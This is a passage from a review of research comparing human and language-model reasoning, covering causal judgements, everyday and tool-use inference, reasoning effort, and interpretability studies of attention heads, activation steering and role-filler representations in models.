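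Dettki, Lake and colleagues also tested the mutation sampler against the answers. In this model, people reason in steps from a typical starting state and make mistakes because they stop too soon. It fitted the students' answers slightly better than a standard causal model did, with an average of fewer than four steps. It fitted the answers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini no better than the standard model did, and its best fits for them took 26 to 44 steps, so many that the starting state had little effect.

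The contrast could have been exaggerated because the students answered with a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number. If the slider drew the students' answers towards the middle, it would have made their explaining away look weaker than it was. But it would also have shrunk their Markov violations, so it can't explain why people showed these violations and most models didn't.

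### Meaningless names, distractions and step-by-step reasoning

Dettki and colleagues then changed the content of the problems. In one version they replaced names such as "urbanisation" with random strings of ten characters. In another they added irrelevant text, either filler in mock Latin or sentences from one of the other stories. They asked for each judgement both directly and after step-by-step reasoning, which made eight combinations.

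Irrelevant text impaired the models' reasoning the most. It weakened explaining away in many models and made Markov violations more common, though still less common than in the students. It also made the models' answers harder to fit with a single causal model, especially when the names were meaningless. Step-by-step reasoning undid much of this. Explaining away mostly returned to its earlier level, and a causal model fitted to ten of the judgements predicted the eleventh better.

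Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in almost the same way in all eight combinations. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers varied a lot when it had to respond immediately, but became much more consistent when it could reason first. These results are good evidence that at least some language models can apply a causal rule in nearly the same way whatever the causes are called. They don't show that models are more consistent than people, because no students saw the versions with random names or irrelevant text.

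### Dropped ornaments and improvised tools

*INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, tested 147 people and four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. It used short stories that are much closer to everyday life than colliders about urbanisation. In one, somebody either drops a glass ornament or gently puts it down, and the question is what happens next. The rest of the story and the possible answers are the same in both versions, so a good reasoner has to notice the one detail that matters.

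When a story required only one inference, GPT-4o was about three percentage points less accurate than people, and the smaller models were further behind. All four models trailed people by more when the inference was about what objects are for or what characters intended, and did better relative to people when it was about what characters felt. When a story required two inferences, GPT-4o did about as well as people. These averages don't show whether people and models got the same stories wrong, but the uneven gaps suggest that some kinds of everyday knowledge are easier to pick up from text than others.

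Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) also studied knowledge of what objects can do, in *Reasoning about Affordances*. They asked people and models to choose a replacement for a missing tool. To hammer in a nail, for instance, they could choose a saucepan, a screwdriver, a saw or something irrelevant. The saucepan is best because it is heavy, hard and flat, but the screwdriver and the saw are more closely associated with hammers, so a system that simply picked the most closely associated object would choose wrongly.

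The table shows the percentage of correct choices in their second experiment, with 296 people and 20 such problems.

| | Four options | Four options, after assessing each object | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | – | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 86 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 81 | 65 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51 | 55 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47 | 52 | 35 |

GPT-4o was no longer reliably worse than people once it assessed each object before choosing. Assessing the objects first helped more in the first experiment, because the ordinary instructions there allowed it to give only its choice. With those instructions it scored about 12 points below people, but it almost exactly matched them when it could write out its assessment.

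The models' written assessments suggest how GPT-4o differs from GPT-3.5. When the task was to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 noted that a wig is a hair accessory and never chose it. GPT-4o compared the strands of hair to bristles and chose the wig every time. Even when their overall scores were similar, people and models could differ on particular problems. To cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80% of people in the first experiment chose a ruler. Both GPT models nearly always rejected the ruler as too blunt and tended to choose a peeler, even after assessing each object. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that knowing a thin, hard edge is enough may require experience of handling rulers and cucumbers.

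### How long people and models think

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study in which Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues also compared how much effort people and reasoning models put into seven kinds of problem. They measured people's response times and counted the tokens (words and pieces of words) that the models wrote before answering. For both people and models, arithmetic took the least effort, and puzzles about how one grid of coloured squares turns into another took the most.

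In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), people's average effort on each kind of problem had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the model DeepSeek-R1. Among problems of the same kind, the average correlation was 0.57. The 0.97 figure is based on only seven points, and a few very easy or very hard kinds of problem can produce a high correlation on their own.

People and models could find the same sums hard even if they solved them quite differently, because by any method, adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two. In Hu and Wang's study, people took longer over sums that involve carrying when the numbers were in digits, but not reliably when they were in words, and the larger of two OpenAI models showed the same pattern. This similarity is harder to explain by the number of steps, because carrying is part of the sum in either format.

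Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, because the form of such a problem doesn't show how hard it is. People and models still tended to put more effort into the same problems, and they made similar errors.

When people and models get stuck, however, they seem to behave differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda's data by comparing attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people who succeeded had spent longer than people who failed, whereas models that failed had written more than models that succeeded. Results on the everyday stories from Prunty and colleagues were similar, though the difference between people who succeeded and people who failed was too small to be sure of. On a third task, about relations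 between things, success was associated with more effort for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately.

One plausible explanation is that some people give up early on a puzzle they can't solve, while a model keeps writing. The same problems can still be hard for both, even if people and models respond to the difficulty differently.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement makes sense if content matters most when background knowledge suggests a wrong answer. This happens when a syllogism has a believable but invalid conclusion, and perhaps with Ali and the painting. It happened much less with the colliders, because the original experimenters chose subjects that students were unlikely to know much about. Neither the students' judgements nor the models' differed significantly between sociology, the weather and the economy. If there was little background knowledge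 to mislead the models, these problems couldn't show how well they reason when such knowledge is misleading.

The collider problems also included the causal rule, while nobody told Studdiford and Lupyan's participants that turning around leaves a city where it was. But GPT-4o tended to answer from common sense even when it conflicted with the causes stated in Yamin and colleagues' stories. The letter puzzles disputed by Webb and colleagues and Lewis and Mitchell involve a similar conflict, since a shuffled alphabet has a new order that conflicts with a very familiar one. A better test would give people and models the same collider problems, in which familiar causes have surprising effects, such as a spilled drink that keeps a table dry.

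Time to reason explains some of the remaining differences between studies. It made models more consistent about colliders and better at choosing tools, so studies of immediate answers, such as Studdiford and Lupyan's, may find larger effects of content than studies that let models write out their reasoning first. But the PaLM 2 models that shared people's fallacies had reasoned step by step, and doing so didn't stop GPT-4o from making errors based on common sense in the stories by Yamin and colleagues. Taking longer doesn't always make people less sensitive to content either. In the selection task that Lampinen and colleagues used, the slowest 15% of people did better than chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones.

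Results also depend on the strength of the model. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) used 150 problems designed to tempt people into a quick mistake. One problem asks when a colony that doubles every day was half its full size, if it reached full size after 60 days. The answer is 59 days, and the tempting mistake is to halve 60 and say 30. The earliest models mostly gave confused answers, later ones made the tempting mistake, and these human-like mistakes disappeared in ChatGPT.

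If other abilities develop in this order, models will resemble people most closely at an intermediate stage, when they are capable enough to make the errors people make but not yet capable enough to avoid them. GPT-3.5's weak performance on colliders and tools and Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady performance would fit this pattern. The logic studies fit it less well. In the tests by Lampinen and colleagues, larger models were more accurate but not consistently less sensitive to content. The larger PaLM 2 models were more prone to people's fallacies, even as they became more accurate than people.

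## Which parts of a language model produce its human-like answers?

The strongest candidates for producing human-like answers are attention heads that respond to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a statue is north of Ali. Studdiford and Lupyan found that switching these heads off made models resemble people less on everyday problems, and that switching off other heads reduced the resemblance less. The experiments show that these heads matter for the resemblance, but they are weaker evidence that the models reason mainly by pattern matching.

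### How to score an attention head

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. The layers contain two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head might carry "North" from the first sentence of a problem to the end, where the model has to answer. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the numbers at each position separately.

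Studdiford and Lupyan studied only the attention heads. They assumed that a model that fails a problem about soup and a stove has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it in context, and research has linked attention heads to the ability to use knowledge in context. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) also studies heads, because earlier work had found that they capture how the things mentioned in a text relate to each other.

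The study's main set contained 433 everyday problems, and the researchers wrote six variants of each. For the problem about Ali and the painting, three content variants replace the painting with a vase, a plant or a statue, without affecting the answer. Three abstraction variants replace "North" with "South", "East" or "West", which changes the answer.

They then used activation patching. They ran the model on a variant, recorded the activity of one head, and ran the model on the original problem with the recorded activity in place of that head's own. The rest of the model still started from the original problem. If the logit difference changes, the head must carry something that differs between the two texts and affects the answer. Each head gets two scores, one from the content variants and one from the abstraction variants:

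score = average size of (logit difference before patching − logit difference after patching)

In an invented example, a model favours "north" over "south" by a logit difference of 4.0. Replacing one head's activity with its activity from the statue problem lowers the difference to 1.5, so the head's content score for this variant is 2.5. Using its activity from the "South" problem instead lowers the difference only to 3.6, which gives an abstraction score of 0.4. This head is much more sensitive to what is north of Ali than to whether the direction is north or south. The scores measure only the size of a change, so a patch that raised the difference from 4.0 to 6.5 would also score 2.5.

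Patching each of the 1,472 heads in Gemma 2 27B, one of the models, with six variants of each of 433 problems would take about 3.8 million runs. To cover more models with less computing, the researchers used an approximation called direct logit attribution. Each head adds its output to a running total, and the model calculates its logits from the final total. The researchers could therefore estimate how far each head's output pushes the model towards the correct answer, and compare this between a problem and its variants. This takes only one run for each text, or about 3,000 in all.

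The approximation leaves out any effect a head has by changing what later layers receive. This matters most for heads in earlier layers, where the content-sensitive heads tended to be. Studdiford and Lupyan checked the approximation by switching off individual heads, and found that the estimated and actual effects agreed well. This is reassuring, although switching a head off isn't the same as replacing its activity with activity from another problem.

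### What happened when the researchers switched heads off

The researchers first asked whether activity in the heads could predict how many people would get a problem right. They fitted a statistical model to some of the problems and tested it on others. It predicted people's accuracy better from activity in content-sensitive heads than in abstraction-sensitive ones.

If certain attention heads help predict people's accuracy, that is only weak evidence that those heads are special. In a separate analysis of Gemma 2 27B, Studdiford and Lupyan picked the 11 heads that most affected the model's answers and measured how widely each spread its attention over the text. These measurements slightly improved predictions of people's accuracy, even after the researchers accounted for the type of problem, how common its wording was and the model's own answers. But randomly chosen heads predicted people's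 accuracy about as well. Information about what people find difficult seems to be spread widely through the model, including in heads that have little effect on its answers.

Ablation, or switching a component off, is a better test because it changes the model. The researchers ablated content-sensitive heads, abstraction-sensitive heads or random heads, and each time measured the correlation between the model's logit differences and people's accuracy. They did this for the 433 main problems and for another 96 made from six scenarios, with 16 problems per scenario. Problems from the same scenario differed only in the object named. The table compares the effects of ablating content-sensitive heads with those of ablating the others, both in Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people, and in 15 models together. A negative number means that ablating content-sensitive heads lowered the correlation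 or the logit difference by more.

| | Correlation with people, compared with abstraction heads | Correlation with people, compared with random heads | Logit difference, compared with abstraction heads | Logit difference, compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, main problems | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.42 | +0.65 |
| 15 models together, main problems | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
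| Gemma 4 12B, problems differing only in the object | −0.45 | −0.61 | −3.19 | +3.40 |

Content-sensitive heads clearly contributed most to the models' resemblance to people. On the main problems, ablating abstraction-sensitive heads reduced this resemblance about as much as ablating random heads. The models did have heads that responded to the structure of a problem, and Studdiford and Lupyan accept that language models may contain genuine world models.

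### Could the loss of resemblance be general damage?

Some of the lost resemblance to people could be a side effect of worse performance. Across the 15 models, ablating content-sensitive heads also lowered the logit difference by more than ablating random heads did, and a model that gets worse at the problems for any reason would probably resemble people less.

The results for Gemma 4 12B suggest that general damage isn't the whole explanation. On the main problems, ablating random heads lowered the model's logit difference more than ablating content-sensitive heads did, but reduced its resemblance to people less. If general damage were the whole explanation, ablating random heads would have reduced the resemblance more. The positive figure for problems that differ only in the object is harder to interpret, because the model tended to favour the wrong answer on them. Anything that weakened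 its preferences would have raised the logit difference towards zero without making the model any better at the problems.

It would help to repeat the comparison with random heads whose ablation lowers accuracy by the same amount. If the content-sensitive heads still mattered more for the resemblance to people, general damage would be a much less plausible explanation for all 15 models.

The researchers ablated heads by setting their output to zero, which adds some uncertainty because it can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Later layers may then make errors that have little to do with what the head normally does. Ablating random heads partly controls for this, but zeroing a head whose output is usually large changes the model's state more than zeroing one whose output is usually small. A common alternative is to replace a head's output with its average over many texts.

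### Could the test favour content-sensitive heads?

The examples that Studdiford and Lupyan give suggest two ways in which the patches could have made content look more important than structure.

One problem is that many abstraction variants don't reverse the choice the model faces. If the painting is east of Ali, it stays east when Ali turns around, but the model's two options are still "north" and "south". A head that tracked direction perfectly should push the model towards "south" only in the variant with "South". Averaging over all three variants could therefore make such a head look less sensitive to structure than it is.

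A content variant also usually changes more of the text. Replacing "painting" with "statue" in the problem about Ali changes two words, whereas replacing "North" with "South" changes only one. A head may respond more strongly simply because more of its input is different. Researchers could check this by changing the same number of words in each kind of variant and using only abstraction variants that swap the correct and incorrect answers.

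A different difficulty is that the 96 problems that vary only in the object can't show whether a model relies more on content or on structure in general. Within each scenario, the structure and correct answer stay the same, so people's accuracy can vary only with the object or by chance. A model can match that variation only through components that respond to objects. If it matches people at all, ablating enough of those components is bound to reduce the match, while heads that track the relation have no differences to respond to. The large effects on these problems do show that the researchers found the right heads, but the main problems are better evidence about what a model relies on because they vary in both content and structure.

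The paper also calls the ablated heads "neurons", although a neuron is a single unit and a head produces many numbers. A head could encode both the object and the relation in different combinations of those numbers, so ablating it could remove both. This makes it risky to treat the two groups of heads as two separate ways of reasoning.

The researchers also didn't score the MLP layers, which many specialists think store much of a model's factual knowledge. If the model associates "Chicago" with a map and "painting" with a room, MLP layers may supply those associations before any attention head passes them on. They may also help track directions. The experiments compare attention heads with each other, so they can't show how much of the model's overall reasoning depends on content.

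### A structural circuit in a small model

Studies of logic problems can separate structure from content more cleanly, because a researcher can replace every meaningful word with a letter. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes the argument "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct completion is C. They found that the model reaches it in four stages:

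1. Some early heads favour B, because they repeat the first premise.
2. Other heads register that B appears in both premises.
3. One head uses this information to suppress B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, and it becomes the likelier answer.

The procedure depends on the argument's structure, although a logician wouldn't solve the problem this way. The procedure worked equally well when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers. These heads were also enough on their own, at least for arguments with letters. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model did as well as before.

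With real words, ablating the same heads still made the model worse, so they were necessary. They were also enough for most of its performance when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal," but not when a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond."

Kim and colleagues then ran a test much like a content patch. The model has to choose between "blond" and "people", so it shouldn't matter whether the argument is about pilots or some other group. When the terms were letters, changing the first one made almost no difference on average. When they were words, changing the first one lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.66, though the effect varied greatly between arguments. They concluded that additional heads bring in knowledge of the world, which interferes with the structural procedure.

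This model, too, had some components that respond to structure and others that respond to content. Its structural heads were essential for answering correctly, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan found that on everyday problems, ablating abstraction-sensitive heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating content-sensitive ones. The problems themselves may explain some of this contrast, because a model can complete the argument without knowing anything about A, B and C but can't predict what happens to a glass without knowing something about glass.

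Kim and colleagues tested both whether the model needed a set of heads and whether those heads were enough on their own. The same test would be useful for everyday problems. If a model with only its content-sensitive heads working normally still did worse on the problems that people find hard, the case that those heads produce its human-like answers would be much stronger.

### How models confuse a valid argument with a believable one

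More recent work with larger models suggests how content affects their judgements about logic. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms with true or false conclusions. They measured the content effect by asking how much a helpful conclusion raised accuracy:

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid arguments with true conclusions − accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions) + (accuracy on invalid arguments with false conclusions − accuracy on invalid arguments with true conclusions)]

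A content effect of 0 means the truth of the conclusion makes no difference on average, and 1 means the model judges validity entirely by whether the conclusion is true. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it correctly judged 100% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. For invalid arguments, it was right 98% of the time when the conclusion was false and 67.5% when it was true. Its content effect was therefore about ½ × (0.39 + 0.31), or 0.35.

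To look for the cause, the researchers took the model's average activity just before it answered "valid" and subtracted its average activity just before it answered "invalid". The difference is a direction in the model's activity that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the model whether conclusions were true or false.

The validity and plausibility directions were similar. On a scale where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated, their similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that the researchers describe in most detail. By comparison, the validity direction had a similarity of at most 0.13 to the directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one category included another. Pushing a model's activity along the plausibility direction could also change its judgments of whether an argument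 was valid, and pushing it along the validity direction could change its judgments of plausibility. Models in which the two directions were more alike tended to have larger content effects.

Some of the overlap might come from the choice of word rather than from reasoning, because "valid" and "true" are similar words and Bertolazzi and colleagues took their measurements just before the model produced one of them. But word choice wouldn't easily explain why the overlap predicts the size of the content effect. The researchers suggest that models learn to associate validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises.

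### Removing content effects without damaging the model

Ablating heads made models less like people but often also made them worse at the problems. Research on logic shows that a more precise intervention can reduce content effects without reducing accuracy. Bertolazzi and colleagues shifted Qwen2.5-32B's activity away from the pattern it had when judging truth and towards the pattern it had when judging validity. Its content effect, which measures how much its mistakes depended on whether the conclusion was believable, fell from 0.35 to 0.07, while its accuracy hardly changed (81.6% to 82.2%).

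Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They pushed a model's internal activity away from the patterns seen when content had misled it and towards those seen when it had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 78% to 85%, and its content effect fell from 31 to 14 percentage points. The simplest version of the method had no effect on two of the eight models when they had no worked examples to follow. A version that adjusted the push to each argument worked on models that hadn't responded.

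These results make it more plausible that content has its own effect inside a model, and that researchers can reduce this effect without disrupting everything else the model does. A similar intervention on everyday problems would test Studdiford and Lupyan's conclusion better than setting heads to zero. If the model stayed just as accurate but answered much less like people, general damage couldn't explain the change.

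### Early heads and late layers

The studies' results seem to differ on where in the model content has its effect. The content-sensitive heads that Studdiford and Lupyan found tended to be in earlier layers. Valentino and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from a model's activity whether an argument was valid and whether it was plausible. The probes did best about three quarters of the way through the model. Pushing activity along the validity or plausibility direction worked only in late layers.

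These findings are compatible because the methods measure different things. A probe shows where information is easiest to decode, not which component put it there. Early heads could identify the object and pass that information to later layers, which could combine it with other information before the model answers. The tasks also differ, since judging whether an argument is valid requires comparing three sentences, while a model can start treating a painting differently from a city as soon as it processes the word. To find out whether the task explains the difference in findings, researchers would need to score the same heads on both kinds of problem.

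Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, examined which answer a model would favour if processing stopped at each layer. Asked for the capital of Illinois, a model might favour Chicago in its middle layers and switch to Springfield later. Medium-sized models showed this kind of switch most strongly. When belief conflicted with logic in a syllogism, models generally took more layers to settle on the correct answer, but the researchers found no sign that they were more likely to start with the believable answer and then correct it.

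So these syllogisms provide no good evidence that models first match a pattern and then use logic to overrule it. Content and structure might instead affect the answer together. The way a model's preference developed across its layers helped predict people's accuracy and response times, even after accounting for its final answer. This fits Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that activity inside a model contains information about people that its answers don't. But Hu and colleagues only observed the models, so they can't say which components are responsible.

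### When a model reasons before it answers

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. When Bertolazzi and colleagues let Qwen2.5-32B reason step by step, its content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.10. In Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, it fell from 0.21 to 0.01. Yet the directions for validity and plausibility overlapped about as much as before. So the overlap can't be enough on its own to produce a large content effect, and Bertolazzi and colleagues don't know how writing out the steps reduces the effect while the overlap remains.

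The heads that make immediate answers human-like may likewise matter much less when a model reasons before answering. This is hard to check because each word the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so a head can affect the answer at many points. Dura (2026) argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* that patching a head at a single position misses these effects, and instead follows heads across all of the written reasoning. Nobody has yet used this method to compare content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads on problems like the one about Ali.

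## Can a system that matches patterns also be abstract?

A system can match patterns and also be abstract, because some patterns consist only of structure. "Dog, cup, dog" and "seven, blue, seven" share the pattern ABA, and a network that can continue this pattern with any words has learned something that doesn't depend on content. There is good evidence that language models learn such patterns, but less evidence about when they rely on them, especially in everyday problems, where familiar content can suggest a different answer.

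### Making sense of nonsense

To show how far pattern matching can go, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most or all of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary texts with invented ones. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed". The start of one sentence from a passage about American law became "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint, the strith phlaint is whoaped". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated this as "If a state law conflicts with federal law, the state law is invalidated", which matches the original.

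The invented words don't resemble the ones they replaced, so Gemini can't have translated them one by one and had to use the relations between them. For instance, the passage describes two kinds of phlaint, and when they lyss, one gets whoaped and the other doesn't. Few familiar topics fit all the relations in the passage.

Gemini might have seen the legal passage in training, though its version used cigarette labels as the example where the original used hearing-aid labels. So the researchers also tested it on texts too new to have been in its training data, including a sports article on the day it appeared. Gemini correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards". It got other details wrong, such as turning a player's years of "relative mediocrity" into years of "steady growth".

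Content still mattered in these tests, since numbers like 88 and 884 suggest American football. OpenAI's o3 translated a disguised question about whether a Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw as one about the flavouring MSG. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 wrote about Dutch smoked beef instead. The paper mostly presents worked examples, so it doesn't establish how often models succeed.

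But the examples show that models can match a text by its structure and then fill that structure with the most familiar content that fits. Filling in familiar content is useful for translation, but it could mislead a model about the painting.

### Rules that work for any word

A cleaner test of abstraction uses material with no familiar content. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B on short sequences that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. The model saw two complete sequences and had to finish a third. The researchers drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

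The researchers traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

1. In early layers, some heads compare the tokens within each sequence and label them by role. In "dog, cup, dog", the last word gets the label A because it matches the first.
2. In middle layers, other heads use the labels in the complete sequences to predict which label comes next.
3. In late layers, a third group finds the word with that label in the unfinished sequence, and the model gives that word as its answer.

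The researchers checked that the first two groups of heads carried roles and not words by using pairs of texts in which the same word had different roles. "Dog, cup, dog" and "cup, dog, dog" both end in "dog", but the last word is an A in the first sequence and a B in the second. When the researchers patched activity from one text into the other, the model shifted towards the answer that the source text's rule would give. In a second test they kept the rule and swapped the words, which picked out the third group of heads. The first two groups also produced similar outputs whenever the role was the same, whatever the word.

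The second stage is a version of a simpler mechanism found in many language models, called "induction heads". These match patterns by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting that whatever followed it will follow again. When heads do much the same with labels in place of words, the result is a rule that works for any word. So pattern matching and abstract rules needn't be rival mechanisms, since abstract rules can be built from pattern matching.

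The result is limited because random tokens have no associations that could mislead the model. It shows that Llama 3 70B can apply a content-invariant rule to such tokens, but not that it does so when the content has familiar associations, such as that between a painting and a museum.

### Roles and fillers inside models

Sentences need more than two labels. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested whether models represent them as fillers bound to roles, in a form that one of the authors, Paul Smolensky, proposed in the 1980s. Each word has a list of numbers, and so does each role. To bind a word to a role, one multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second, which gives a grid. The sentence is the sum of the grids:

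"cats chase dogs" = cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object

Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with 2 and 1 in the first column and 1 and 3 in the second. "Dogs chase cats" swaps the columns. If the network only added the words together, it would get the same result, (3, 4), for both sentences. The numbers for "subject" are the same whichever animal does the chasing, so an exact code of this kind has role-filler independence.

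McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this form to the activity inside GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI whose weights are public. They then replaced the model's activity for the input with the formula's output and let the model answer. Its accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks, which included arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a piece of code does and turning statements into questions.

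They could also edit a single part of the representation. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" in its old role and added it in a new one, and the model then answered as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, this worked about 90% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model stores "economists-as-subject" as a single unit, much like the John-as-lover feature in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They left some combinations of word and role out of the data they used to fit the formula. On every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, the formula still predicted the model's activity for those combinations better than it could have if each were a separate unit.

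These results are strong evidence that a language model can have reusable parts and that its answers depend on them. They are weaker evidence about everyday reasoning, because the tasks all rewarded attention to form and the researchers had to specify the roles themselves. In a separate test on complicated sentences, a word's position, counted from each end, described the models' activity better than its grammatical role did, so the structure may be shallower than grammar.

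The structure was also inexact. McCoy and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct a sentence from a model's activity at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's own activity, but 96% from the formula's approximation of that activity, probably because the formula is a tidier version of a structure that the model represents only roughly. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems. They suggest that the remaining differences may be useful because they could let a network combine strict rules with looser statistical knowledge.

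Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that the same idea explains why several common ways of studying models work, including probes and activation patching. For example, if two sentences differ only in their subject, everything else cancels when one subtracts one from the other:

"the actor will see the chef" − "the linguist will see the chef" = (actor − linguist) ⊗ subject

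The difference should therefore be the same whatever the verb and object, and the researchers found that predictions based on this assumption worked about as well as measured differences, or better. But the formula accounted for only a little over 60% of the variation in activity in some of the language models they tested. The rest could be noise or the effect of particular combinations of words. All the sentences used one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, so there was little chance for different words to suggest very different scenes.

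Studdiford and Lupyan cite this work when they acknowledge that content-sensitive components could produce content-invariant behaviour. A head that carries "painting, as the thing to the north" will change its activity if a statue replaces the painting, even in a system that treats both alike. This change would not affect how later layers in an exact system work out a direction, but some of it could affect the answer in an inexact system. A model that represents "north of" as a relation could therefore still show a content effect.

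### Learning the rule or a shortcut

Whether a network learns an abstract rule depends heavily on what it trains on. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. To see whether a network represented the rule separately from the tokens, they measured its average activity at the last token of ABA examples, where that token is an A, and of ABB examples, where it is a B. They then edited its activity on a new ABA problem:

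new activity = old activity − average for A + average for B

A network with an abstract rule should now finish the sequence as if the example had been ABB. Li and Webb call the share of problems where this happens the flip rate.

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| Each token always has the same role | near 0% |
| Any token can have either role | 98% |
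| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |

The networks with 200 examples failed on new problems. The networks whose tokens always kept one role were almost always right on new problems of the kind they had trained on, but they could succeed by learning which tokens were As and which were Bs. Li and Webb then reversed the roles at test time. Networks trained with fixed roles on a small vocabulary failed, while those trained on larger vocabularies passed, perhaps because one rule is easier to learn than the role of every token.

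The network's design mattered much less. Flip rates stayed high when Li and Webb removed standard design features that seem suited to handling symbols, and even simple networks without attention heads developed the abstract mechanism.

Research on the board game Othello found a similar contrast. Yildirim and Paul describe a network that learned to predict legal moves from randomly generated games. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activity, and when they changed that representation, its moves changed to match. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared this kind of network with one trained on championship games. The test replaced a network's chosen move with another legal one and let the network continue. The network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.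 Champions avoid most legal moves, so training on their games probably did little to teach the network what happens after an unusual one.

The same paper shows that a network can predict accurately even when its world model is incoherent. One test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place, as it should if it has a map. A network trained on random routes scored 100% when the test covered only the next step, but 50% when it covered longer continuations.

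Everyday text may have the same weakness as the championship games. It is extremely varied overall, but particular things tend to appear in particular roles. For example, people seldom write about someone turning on a stove while the stew sits on the table. Studdiford and Lupyan found that 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but less than 1% said so about stew. The answers of the language model they tested on these problems varied even more with the object. If stew is nearly always the thing on the stove, a learner can do well with that association, without needing the rule. This explanation fits Li and Webb's results, but nobody has tested it by changing how often stew appears on tables in a model's training text.

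### The dispute over systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was to explain why anyone who can think one thought can also think its structural variants. If networks can learn reusable roles, they might seem to have met it. The current dispute is mostly about a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who said they had answered the challenge. They trained a network on many tiny artificial languages. In one, "dax" might stand for a disc of one colour and "dax blicket" for three of them, and the network had to work out what "kiki blicket" meant, having seen "kiki" only on its own. They reported that it did this at least as systematically as people.

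Goodale and Mascarenhas (*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, 2026) tested the same network on 100 further phrases from one of these languages. They varied which made-up word went with each colour, which shouldn't affect the network's accuracy. The network was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25. On one of the other 24, its accuracy was 76% when the newly learned colour was red and 41% when it was yellow. The network could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, as in its training, but not a word for repeating it nine times or just once.

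*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) reports that 179 of the 200 artificial languages used to validate the network combined their rules in a way that had already appeared in training. The network's success therefore required less generalisation than it seemed to. The network also sometimes treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "thrice", though the examples distinguished the two meanings.

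These failures are strong evidence against the claim that this network is systematic. We can infer little from them about large language models, which train on far more varied material. Goodale and Mascarenhas also didn't test people on their new phrases, though they strongly suspect that people would do better.

Goodale and Mascarenhas's other argument would apply even to a network that never failed. Suppose a language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store them as a list and use all four correctly. But if every speaker of the language knows all four, a list doesn't explain why nobody knows only some of them. A system that builds the sentences from a, b and R does explain it. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did, that networks can behave systematically, but they deny that networks explain why minds are systematic.

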